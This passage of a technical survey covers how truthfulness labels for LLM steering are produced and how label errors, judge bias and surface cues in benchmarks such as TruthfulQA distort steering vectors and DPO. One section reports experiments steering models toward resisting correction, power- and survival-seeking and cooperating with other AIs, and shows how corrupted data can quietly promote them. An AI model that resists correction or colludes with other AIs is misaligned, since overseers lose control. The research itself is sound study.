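A judge model can recognise a paraphrase, but it is much more reliable when it has a reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, using a rule-based checker as the standard. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, had a chance-corrected agreement with the checker of 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with a reference answer. Mathematical answers are unusually easy to compare, but Chandak and colleagues found the same pattern on two sets of general and scientific questions, where they graded the answers by hand.

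Other recent measurements with references or source documents are mostly around 90%:

- In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a Qwen3 judge with 32 billion parameters matched human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers.
- In *DocScope* (2026), GPT-5.4 matched human labels of factual consistency 90.8% of the time, at a cost of 1.6 cents per question.
- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge matched human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions.

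The judge doesn't have to be very large. Han and colleagues tested 54 judge models, and 27 of them agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had a kappa of 0.81, slightly above the 0.79 of a later Llama model with 405 billion. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) reports that a 9-billion-parameter judge trained for TruthfulQA agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. It agreed with people much more than MC2, the multiple-choice metric, did.

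The remaining errors are systematic. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge rejected answers that humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted answers that humans rejected in 0.9%. That means it rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted 3% of the incorrect ones. Many of the rejected answers were factually consistent with the reference but left something out. In a truth hierarchy, this error would put true but brief answers in the untruthful group.

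*LLMpedia* (2026) has a related problem with its three labels: supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. Out of 99 claims, the judge labeled 33 as refuted, while human experts labeled 24 as refuted. The judge and the experts disagreed most often about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just did not mention it.

Agreement also depends on the human annotator. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judge models agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims, and with a second annotator, who had a different sample, on 80.4% to 90.2%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

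Researchers can overfit the instructions they give to a judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) refined its instructions with a DeepSeek judge until the judge's scores better matched 540 human labels. The judge's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.56 on those items but fell to 0.35 on 108 new ones. A Kimi judge with the same instructions stayed at 0.71, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.74 to 0.75 on the new items.

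### Judge models without a reference answer

Labelling is harder when the judge has to determine the truth itself. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a comparison by Renault and colleagues in which Grok-3 agreed with professional fact-checkers on only 57.9% of 188 social media posts. The labels were true, false and uncertain, which allowed more ways to disagree than a true/false test.

*Fact-check?* also compares Grok with a second AI system, Perplexity, on a different set of posts. Among the posts Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These figures are higher partly because the posts and categories differ, but two models can also make the same mistake. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of truth, especially for common misconceptions, which many models have seen in training.

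Giving the judge a search engine may not make its labels reliable. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compares models with the fact-checking site PolitiFact, using about 12,000 claims in its main tests. The models needed selected evidence to be reliable, even when they could reason at length and search the web. So a judge's labels mostly reproduce those of a good reference, with some errors, if it is given one, and otherwise reflect the model's own judgment.

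### Answer variants written by a model

For datasets with only one reference answer, Liao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write varied but faithful versions. They did this only for clearly defined questions that did not need further human judgement.

If the variants are faithful, they are as true as the original, so QRAE's best-over-truthful loss trains the model on a difference in wording between the dataset and GPT-4 rather than a difference in truth. If a variant is unfaithful, training treats a false answer as true. Liao and colleagues report no check for unfaithful variants.

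Two experiments in *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) suggest how often a generated answer fails to match its intended label. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a true and a false answer in plain language to each of 182 factual questions, and GPT-5.4 confirmed both labels for 179 of the pairs. In the other, the researchers prescribed the style of each answer in detail, and false answers repeatedly became true during the rewriting. The researchers revised their instructions to prevent this, but a check still flagged 40 of the 111 pairs in the final set because the false answer's claim had shifted. A shifted claim can still be false, and the researchers checked every pair against sources before using it.

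Plain rewriting therefore seems to preserve truth fairly well, but models also leave stylistic traces in the text they write. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, which is based largely on human examinations, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which adds false options written by GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing.

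### Pseudo-labels from a few examples

Pseudo-labels extend a small number of existing labels to unlabelled answers. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV). The method adds TSV to the activations of a finished answer, at one layer, to make true and false answers easier to tell apart. Unlike the vectors described so far, TSV doesn't change what the model writes.

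The method takes the last token's activation at the final layer and scales it to length 1. Call this r. It also keeps a prototype for each class, μ_true and μ_false, which is a running average of r for that class, also scaled to length 1. The probability that an answer is true depends on which prototype r is closer to:

P(true) = exp(κ·μ_true·r) / [exp(κ·μ_true·r) + exp(κ·μ_false·r)]

Here κ is a constant set to 10 and is unrelated to Cohen's kappa. The first stage of training adjusts the vector so that these probabilities fit the labelled examples (32 for TruthfulQA).

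In the second stage, the method labels the model's answers to other questions. Park and colleagues require the share of true labels to match the share among the labelled examples, because choosing the nearer prototype for each answer might label almost everything true. This makes the task an optimal transport problem, which means assigning items to destinations with fixed capacities at the lowest total penalty. Here the items are answers, the destinations are "true" and "false", and the penalty for assigning an answer to a class is −log of its probability for that class. A small extra term lets the method split an answer between the classes. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the problem by repeatedly rescaling the assignments, first so that each answer's shares add up to 1 and then so that each class has the right total.

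Suppose four unlabelled answers have P(true) of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Assigning each answer to its nearer prototype would label all four true. But if half of the labelled examples are true, two of the four must be labelled false, and the last two fit that label best. With Park and colleagues' settings, the exact solution gives the answers pseudo-labels of about 1, 0.995, 0.005 and 0.

If all four answers were true, the method would have mislabeled two of them. A confidence filter reduces this risk by keeping only the answers whose pseudo-labels fit their original probabilities well. It measures fit by cross-entropy, which is 0.11 and 0.23 for the first two answers but 1.20 and 0.92 for the last two. If the filter kept two answers, it would discard the last two.

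Among the 128 most confident answers, 95.3% of the pseudo-labels were correct on TruthfulQA and 89.1% on TriviaQA. Among the top 512, 81.8% and 87.0% were correct. On TruthfulQA, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector had an AUC of 0.809 when trained on only the 32 labelled examples. Adding pseudo-labels raised the AUC to 0.842, compared with 0.855 when all the training data had correct labels. Pseudo-labels provided most of the benefit of full labelling, although the researchers also used 100 labelled questions to choose their settings.

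In an appendix to *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, the researchers flipped some of the correct pseudo-labels until 25% were wrong. The AUC fell 2.9 points to 0.813, which erased most of the 3.3 points that the pseudo-labels had added. The researchers call the method robust because they consider the drop small.

Even the "correct" labels in these experiments are automatic. An answer counts as true if BLEURT, a trained measure of text similarity, scores its similarity to the reference answer above a threshold such as 0.5. Using GPT-4o for the labels lowered the AUC on TruthfulQA from 0.842 to 0.751 for the Llama model but hardly changed it for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Pseudo-labels also reproduce errors in the model's activations. If a model represents a popular misconception in much the same way as a fact, the method will probably label the misconception true.

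### Shortcuts in multiple-choice TruthfulQA

True and false answers can differ in ways unrelated to truth, even if every label is correct. In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, for example, two simple tricks often identify the correct answer without using the question.

The first trick is to eliminate answers that imply one another. If one option is that a song is about smoking weed and another is that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. The second is to pick the odd one out, since many false options are variations on the same misconception. On a sample of 256 questions, guessing would score 22.4%, while picking the odd one out would score 73%.

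A decision tree can apply both tricks and guess from whichever set of remaining options is smaller. In theory it could reach 79.6%, though this may be a slight overestimate because of an error in the hand labelling. A working version, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks with the question hidden, scored 66.6%.

The benchmark's creators responded with the two-option version, which covers 790 of the 817 questions. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on it than on the original, and they concluded that models had probably not been using the tricks much. This is only modest evidence, because it is also easier to guess correctly between two options. The tested models also had not trained on the benchmark's answers, whereas steering methods do.

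The new version removes the odd-one-out trick, but a classifier can still do well without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on half of the pairs, showing it only the two answers, and it chose correctly in 83% of the other half. Some of this accuracy may come from real knowledge, since a model can tell that watermelons don't grow in people's stomachs without seeing the question.

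### Six surface features

Namjoo and colleagues used a classifier that cannot know any facts. It receives six numbers about each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation such as "No" or "Nothing"
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are different from one another

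A logistic regression on these numbers correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers in the two-option version, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUC was 0.715. Negation was the most useful cue, and removing the two negation features lowered the AUC to 0.592. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

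Namjoo and colleagues point out that negation is often the natural way to correct a misconception. The link between negation and true answers therefore comes partly from the questions the benchmark asks, not just from careless writing. It is still a poor guide to truth elsewhere, since a false answer can just as easily begin with "No".

The problem is much worse in HaluEval QA, a dataset of correct answers paired with false ones written by a model. The same six features give an AUC of 0.973, almost all of it from length, because the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Labeling every answer longer than 27 characters as false is 93.3% accurate, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% on the actual task. HaluBench, another benchmark, has the same flaw in its 10,000 examples taken from HaluEval QA. In MedHallu, a medical dataset with false answers written by a model, the AUC is 0.821,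 and length explains only part of it.

### Pruning the pairs and reversing the cues

Namjoo and colleagues developed Audit-Prune to remove the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. For each pair, it calculates the difference between the true and false answers on every feature, in standard deviations. It keeps only differences in the same direction as the dataset's average difference for that feature, weights each by how heavily the classifier relies on the feature, and adds them up to get the pair's score.

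For example, suppose a true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than its false partner, and the classifier's weight for negations is 0.8. This adds 1.2 to the pair's score. If true answers in the dataset tend to be longer, but this one is shorter than its partner, the length difference adds nothing.

The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier, and repeats until the AUC is at or below a chosen limit. It then puts back any pair that doesn't push the AUC over the limit. With a limit of 0.53, this left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. The cuts were uneven across topics. The procedure kept all 6 pairs about misinformation, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics.

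To test whether the cues mislead classifiers that read activations, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs with the cues reversed. The false answers open with a negation, contain a hedge and are longer, while the true ones are short positive statements. Their second test set was the 131 plainly written pairs left from their other experiment. They trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of nine small language and embedding models, using either all 790 pairs or the pruned set. Accuracy on the two tests, in percent, was as follows for three of the models.

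| Model | Reversed cues, trained on all pairs | Reversed cues, trained on pruned pairs | Plain answers, trained on all pairs | Plain answers, trained on pruned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |

Pruning significantly improved accuracy on reversed cues for five of the nine models, and made no significant difference on plain answers for any of them. The smaller number of pairs doesn't explain the improvement, because the Llama classifier averaged only 24.2% on reversed cues when trained on random sets of 476 pairs. But even after pruning, that classifier did worse than guessing on reversed cues. Either it still relies on cues that the six features don't capture, or the reversed answers are themselves confusing. Some are contorted, such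 as one claiming that nothing cleanses toxins like fresh juice.

### What a steering vector could learn from these pairs

The classifiers in this test resemble the probes in Inference-Time Intervention, so those probes could rely on the same cues. A steering vector computed as a mean difference can also pick them up. Suppose, for simplicity, that opening with a negation adds a fixed vector n to an answer's activation. The average true answer then contains 0.25·n and the average false answer 0.06·n, so the steering vector includes 0.19·n. Adding this vector would push the model toward "No" even when the true answer is "Yes". Differences in hedging would enter the vector in the same way, although they are much smaller in TruthfulQA.

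A trained edit such as QRAE's could learn the same shortcut. The problem can also occur in datasets built for steering, not just in reused benchmarks. In one dataset made to compute a hallucination vector, the shorter answer is correct 65% of the time.

Before training, researchers can check for this with a classifier that never sees the question. Computing the six features requires no language model, and fitting a logistic regression to a few hundred pairs takes seconds. Both answers to a question should go in the training set or both in the test set, so that the classifier can't benefit from having seen one of them. If accuracy is well above 50%, an edit could reduce its loss through style alone. Accuracy near 50% rules out only the features tested, and the word lists for negation and hedging work only in English. If the check finds a problem, researchers can prune the pairs or rewrite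 the answers, but rewritten answers need another check for truth.

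## What labelling errors do to the steering vector

Even a good judge model's labels differ from human labels on roughly one answer in ten, so most steering vectors are built partly from wrong labels. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and, even more, on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Random errors shorten the vector

Take a question with one true and one false answer, and let x be the activation on the true answer minus the activation on the false one. The steering vector d is the average of x over all pairs. If the labeller swaps the two answers, the pair contributes −x instead. If the labeller swaps a random fraction e of the pairs, the expected average is

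(1 − e)·d − e·d = (1 − 2e)·d

When 20% of the labels are wrong, the steering vector keeps 60% of the length it would have with no errors. When 40% are wrong, it keeps 20%. Its direction stays the same until more than half the labels are wrong, when it starts to point toward falsehood.

Many labellers make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The judge in *Beyond Case Law*, for example, rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted 3% of the incorrect ones. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, 96.6% of the answers such a judge accepts are correct (0.85/0.88), as are 13.4% of those it rejects (0.15/1.12). If the errors are otherwise random, the steering vector keeps 0.966 − 0.134, or 83%, of its length.

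A shorter vector matters only if the steering strength, α, stays fixed. Raising α from 1 to 1.67 fully compensates for 20% labelling errors, and researchers usually tune α anyway. Inference-Time Intervention sets the size of its shift in standard deviations, so the length of the mean difference doesn't affect it.

However, labelling errors leave the direction unchanged only on average. A vector computed from a limited number of pairs also contains noise from the particular pairs used, and swapping answers shrinks d without shrinking that noise. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that vectors computed from different sets of 200 to 500 samples had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. If the sets were independent, each vector was within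 about 5.7° of the true average. With 40% errors, d would shrink to a fifth of its length and the angle could grow to 27°. Keeping the angle at 5.7° would require 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, where e is the error rate.

| Pairs swapped | Length left | Pairs needed for the same angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |

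Random errors affect QRAE more, because it also uses the labels to set the strength of each head's edit. For the head in the earlier example, 20% wrong labels in each cluster would cut the squared distance between the means from 10 to 3.6 and raise each variance from 1 to 2.6, which reduces the divergence from 5 to 0.69. A head that started with a divergence of 1 would drop to 0.27. The first head still scores higher, but its lead is much smaller and both edits are weaker. QRAE also computes each divergence from the answers to a single question. TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question, so one wrong label is an error rate of about 14%.

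### Errors that follow a pattern turn it

The calculation so far assumes that every kind of pair is equally likely to have a wrong label. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for truth and the second for length. Subtracting the false answer's activation from the true answer's gives (2, 1) in the half of the pairs where the true answer is longer, and (2, −1) in the half where it is shorter. With correct labels, the length components cancel and d = (2, 0).

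Now suppose that a labeller who likes long answers swaps 40% of the pairs in which the true answer is shorter, and makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 20%, and the average becomes

0.5·(2, 1) + 0.5·0.2·(2, −1) = (1.2, 0.4)

Random errors at the same rate would have given (1.2, 0). These errors also turn the vector by 18°, so it pushes the model toward longer answers as well as true ones. A larger α can restore the truth component to 2, but it raises the length component to 0.67. More pairs from the same labeller would give the same average. Errors concentrated in one topic also turn the vector, toward whatever separates true from false answers in the other topics.

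Surface cues in the answers can also make a vector change direction, even when every label is correct. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much skewed topics in the data damage a vector. They computed vectors for ten AxBench concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from the same number of examples, about 90% of which shared a topic. Their baseline vector was the average activation for a concept minus the average over all concepts.

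With the skewed data, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic accounts for the whole loss.

Deleting a topic requires knowing what it is, but Xenos and colleagues propose a method that uses no topic labels. It keeps only the directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than other examples do. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data. On TruthfulQA, it raised the True*Info of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters from 79.5% to 92.2%, compared with 84.8% for a plain mean difference. These experiments didn't introduce labelling errors, so they don't show whether the method would remove a labeller's bias.

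*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem with vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures. In the paper's task, the model decides whether one statement entails or contradicts another. If the failures fall mostly in one of these classes, the vector captures the difference between the classes instead of between right and wrong. Similarly, a model whose false answers to yes-or-no questions were mostly "Yes" could produce a "truthfulness" vector that mainly represents "No". As one remedy, the paper proposes balancing the classes among the successes and failures before computing the vector.

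### Tests on deliberately corrupted data

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues tested these effects in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) by corrupting the training data for mean-difference vectors. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 7-billion-parameter Mistral and OLMo models. The vectors targeted six behaviours: cooperating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, resisting correction, and seeking power, wealth or survival.

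Each behaviour had 800 training pairs and 200 two-option test questions. Anderson and colleagues measured steering by the gap between the model's raw scores for the two options, averaged over three runs. They tuned the steering strength on clean data, then kept it fixed, so a shorter vector meant a weaker edit.

The experiments with mislabelled pairs agree with the derivation. Swapping the answers in some pairs hardly changed the vector's angle but made it much shorter. Steering remained effective with 10 to 20% of the pairs swapped, but became clearly worse beyond that for most behaviours. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a method that tunes its own strength would be almost unaffected by this kind of error.

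Replacing pairs with strings of random characters did less harm. It also shortened the vector without changing its direction, but had little effect on steering even when 40% of the data was nonsense.

The most harmful corruption replaced some pairs with pairs for a different behaviour. In the Llama model, for example, the vectors for cooperating with other AIs and for resisting correction point in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.67). Mixing data on resisting correction into the cooperation data changed the direction of the cooperation vector, and the steered model then cooperated less and resisted correction more.

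The results were less consistent when the two behaviours were similar, such as cooperating with other AIs and seeking power (0.80). The intended behaviour changed less and sometimes became stronger, but the vector still promoted the injected behaviour. In a minority of tests, the injected behaviour didn't increase in the two larger models.

Such a side effect could easily go unnoticed, because scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed and the intended behaviour remained strong at moderate levels of corruption. Anderson and colleagues also repeated some experiments with 8,068 training pairs, ten times as many as before. Results varied less between runs, but the corruption did about as much damage, as the derivation predicts, because more data averages out noise but doesn't remove a consistent error.

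### When a robust mean helps

A robust mean is an average designed to limit the influence of bad data. The Lee-Valiant estimator, the version that worked best for Anderson and colleagues, first uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data. It then averages again, giving points outside that part less weight the farther away they are.

Suppose correctly labelled answers sit at +1 along some direction and mislabelled ones at −1. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the unweighted mean is 0.6, which is 0.4 from the correctly labelled answers and 1.6 from the mislabelled ones. Halving the weight of the mislabelled answers moves the mean to 0.78. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the unweighted mean is 0.2 and the distances are 0.8 and 1.2, so distance from the mean is a much weaker indicator of which answers are mislabelled.

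In the experiments, the estimator's steering vectors worked as well as vectors from clean data when up to 30% of the pairs were random text. They worked nearly as well when pairs were mislabelled, except when 40% were. When the corrupting pairs came from data for an opposed behaviour, the estimator undid most of the damage.

The robust estimator was less dependable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. With wealth-seeking data corrupted by power-seeking data, the robust vector ended up closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did, because the estimator mistakenly gave less weight to the wealth-seeking examples. Three other robust estimators mostly did little better than the ordinary mean. Anderson and colleagues suspect that activations don't have the bell-shaped distribution these methods assume. Having more dimensions than data points may also make the problem harder,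 but the larger dataset didn't solve the problem.

### What may carry over to truthfulness

Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose six behaviours that are easy to steer, and none of them was truthfulness. The tolerance for 10 to 20% labelling errors may not apply to truthfulness, because it depends on how clearly the two kinds of answer differ and on how much weaker the edit can get before it stops working. The factor 1 − 2e does apply, because it follows from arithmetic for any mean difference.

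Many behaviours are harder to steer. Braun and colleagues tested 36 similar datasets on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. On average, steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Steering worked better on datasets where the activation differences of individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Researchers could therefore compare each pair's difference with the average before steering toward truth, which takes little extra computation.

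Some evidence supports a consistent direction for truth. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), the mean-difference direction outperformed two alternatives at influencing a model's true/false judgements in seven of eight conditions. But the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes are more fragile than earlier work assumed, and that those trained on one task can fail when the instructions change or the questions become harder.

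Labellers can also confuse truth with common belief. A labeller who believes popular misconceptions will consistently mark them true, so these errors resemble data for a second behaviour more than random mistakes. For ordinary facts, the directions for "true" and "commonly believed" are probably similar, which is the case where the robust mean was least dependable.

### Trained edits give wrong labels more weight

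A mean difference gives every pair the same weight, but the pairwise loss gives swapped pairs more weight than correct ones when the margin m favours the true answer. A correct pair has weight σ(−m), while a swapped pair pulls the vector the wrong way with weight σ(m). In the earlier example, where m was 1.0, these weights were 0.27 and 0.73.

If a random fraction e of the pairs is wrong, the net pull toward the truth is

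(1 − e)·σ(−m) − e·σ(m) = 1 − e − σ(m)

| Margin | Pull of a correct pair | Opposite pull of a mislabelled pair | Net pull with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

At a margin of 0, where training starts, the net pull is 60% of what it would be without errors, just as in the mean difference. At a margin of 1.0 it is down to about a quarter. It reaches zero when m = log((1 − e)/e), which is 1.39 for 20% errors. Random errors therefore put a limit on the margin, whereas with perfect labels it would keep growing. The limit is 2.2 with 10% errors and 0.41 with 40%. (A soft label sets a limit like this on purpose.)

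This calculation gives every pair the same margin. An edit that can treat pairs differently could also learn the wrong order for individual mislabelled pairs, which the loss weights most heavily. QRAE's policy, which adjusts the vector to each activation, may be more prone to this than BiPO's single vector. *ROPO* (2024) identifies the same weighting as a weakness of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). To address it, *ROPO* adds a term that makes training more cautious when the model's preference strongly contradicts a label.

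### Flipped labels in preference training

The direct evidence on wrong labels and pairwise losses comes from training a model's weights, not from steering. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the HH-RLHF human-preference dataset. One experiment reverses randomly chosen labels. Another selects which labels to reverse by answer length, so that the training data favour shorter answers. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs in the labelled order. Guessing would score 50%.

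| Labels reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 |

Reversing 10% of the labels by length did more damage than reversing 40% at random. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar decline for random errors, from 63.6% with no errors to 55.2% with 40% errors.

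Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the dataset's original labels are wrong. If so, reversing 20% of the labels at random raises the real error rate to about 35%. The test labels probably contain similar errors, in which case even a perfect model would score only about 75%.

Im and Li also derived how well preference training should work with random labelling errors. In their theory, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as for the angle of a mean difference. It grows faster when the activations for the two kinds of example are less separated.

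Im and Li tested this by fine-tuning Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on two behaviours. Accuracy held up at higher error rates for the behaviour with better-separated activations. For the other, accuracy soon began to fall steadily as errors increased. Separation depends on the model as well as the data. Of the three models they compared, the instruction-trained one had the greatest separation and was the most robust to errors. They suggest measuring separation before training.

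### Repairing the loss

If the labeller makes random errors at a known rate e, a change to the loss can cancel them on average. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) uses

corrected loss = [(1 − e)·(loss as labelled) − e·(loss with the labels reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss with perfect labels. Dividing by 1 − 2e compensates for the errors as a larger α compensates for a shortened mean difference. The correction also makes each mislabelled pair push the vector further in the wrong direction, so it only works across many pairs.

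Other methods try to find the suspicious pairs and give them less weight. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a reversed pair loses 2.4 to 3.2 times as much weight as a correct one. A model trained this way with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed won 53% to 55% of comparisons with a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. Since the comparison model was trained without the reversed labels, some of the advantage must come from something other than finding them. The method may also be reducing the weight of errors that were already in the data.

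Methods that rely on the model's own rankings to detect labelling errors can fail when the errors share a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* tests the loss from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, which gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks as labelled. With 20% random errors, accuracy was 64.2%, above ordinary DPO. When 20% of the labels were instead reversed to favour short answers, accuracy was 49.2%, and with 40% reversed it was 44.9%, worse than guessing. This is probably because the model learns to prefer short answers, and the loss then gives less weight to correct labels that contradict that preference.

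The paper's own method gives less weight to pairs whose margin drops sharply when it slightly perturbs the model's weights. It scored 58.3% with 20% of the labels reversed by length, which is above ordinary DPO's 54.3% but 8.5 points below its own score without reversed labels. With 40% reversed, both methods scored 52.0%.

### Changing the judge

Real labelling errors are neither purely random nor designed by a researcher. One way to see their effect is to change only the labeller. *Steer2Edit* does this for a truthfulness vector in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The vector comes from the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the method converts it into small permanent changes to the weights. QwQ-32B, an open model, first labelled the 408 answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 then relabelled them using the same instructions.

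| | Claude: truthful | Claude: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ: truthful | 222 | 55 | 277 |
| QwQ: false | 11 | 120 | 131 |
| Total | 233 | 175 | 408 |

The judges agreed on 342 of 408 answers (83.8%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. In 55 of the 66 disagreements, QwQ accepted an answer that Claude rejected. No human checked the labels, so the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate.

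Both sets of labels produced a useful edit. The unedited model preferred the truthful answer to a false alternative in 40.3% of the TruthfulQA test questions. This rose to 53.1% with QwQ's labels and 50.6% with Claude's. Average accuracy on commonsense, programming and mathematics tests fell from 65.8% to 62.7% with QwQ's labels and rose to 66.3% with Claude's. The researchers chose the edit's settings using QwQ's labels and kept them for Claude's, which probably favoured QwQ's labels on TruthfulQA.

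If one judge were always right and the other's errors were random, the second judge's vector would be 28% to 36% shorter. But *Steer2Edit* uses only the vector's direction, so the shorter length would not change the edit. The different results must come from a change in direction or from chance variation in the tests. The 2.5-point gap on TruthfulQA would be only about ten questions if the test set was the other half of the benchmark. The experiment suggests that a truthfulness edit can still work despite moderate disagreement about the labels, but it covers only one model and one pair of judges.

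### The Gemini trial

Most of this evidence comes from small open models and concerns errors in the training labels. A Google DeepMind team encountered an error in the test labels during a trial with Gemini 1.5, a commercial model family released in 2024. The team trained BiPO vectors on 256 multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, hoping to make the models more factual in general.

In the first results, on an early version of the smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 questions and their answers in the prompt raised it by only 4, from 74.6% to 78.8%. Even one training step on a single question raised accuracy by about 10 points. Other vectors improved TruthfulQA accuracy by about 11 points with little effect on several tests of general ability, though scores fell somewhat on another test, in which the model reasoned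 step by step.

A data error had reversed the correct answer to every question in the part of HaluEval where the improvement also seemed to appear, with accuracy rising from 25% to 56%. The team discovered the error later.

The arithmetic is the same as for wrong training labels. If a is the real accuracy on a task with two possible answers, and a fraction e of the test labels is wrong, then

measured accuracy = (1 − e)·a + e·(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)·a

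Random errors in the test labels therefore shrink any measured improvement by the factor 1 − 2e. When every label is reversed, e is 1 and the factor is −1, so gains look like losses and vice versa. On this reading, the rise from 25% to 56% was a fall from 75% to 44%. The starting score of 25% was a warning sign because it is far worse than guessing. The team concluded that the vectors had, at best, left HaluEval performance unchanged.

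The next version of Gemini 1.5 changed most of the other results too.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the vector on TruthfulQA | 16 points | 17.6 points, to 92.6% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Training small add-on weights (LoRA) | Gain of 17.8 points | At least 95% |
| Vector trained on one question | Gain of about 10 points | No significant gain |
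| Free-form answers | Steered model won 56.6% of comparisons | Steered answers slightly worse |
| An internal client's preference | Steered model | Model with an instruction in the prompt |

The vector still worked on multiple-choice questions, but the new version of the model learned much more from examples in the prompt, so prompting outperformed steering. In hindsight, the team thought the first version had been unusually poor at learning from examples, which had made steering look better by comparison. QRAE's lead over prompting on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model might likewise shrink on a model that learns more from its prompt.

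The free-form results are a greater concern for truthfulness because the vector made the model's own answers slightly worse, even though it helped the model choose between answers it was given. A Gemini model judged the first round of comparisons. In the second round, the team confirmed the result by rating each pair of answers by hand, without knowing which one came from the steered model.

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, who reported the trial, called the result "largely negative" and said a sceptical colleague had predicted it better. They still thought vectors that act only in chosen situations were promising. They found that ordinary DPO worked about as well as BiPO's two-directional version, and recommended the simpler method.

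The researchers had checked whether the "correct" answers made sense, but not consistently enough to catch the reversed labels in time. They now recommend reading a representative sample of every dataset by hand, including the metadata. This would also have shown them earlier that the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and HaluEval were poor, and that the vector might have learned simple patterns in the answers instead of truthfulness. They would also test free-form answers sooner and use larger test sets, because their validation set had only 256 questions, which made it hard to distinguish improvements of less than about 10% from chance.

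## Labels that state a probability of being correct

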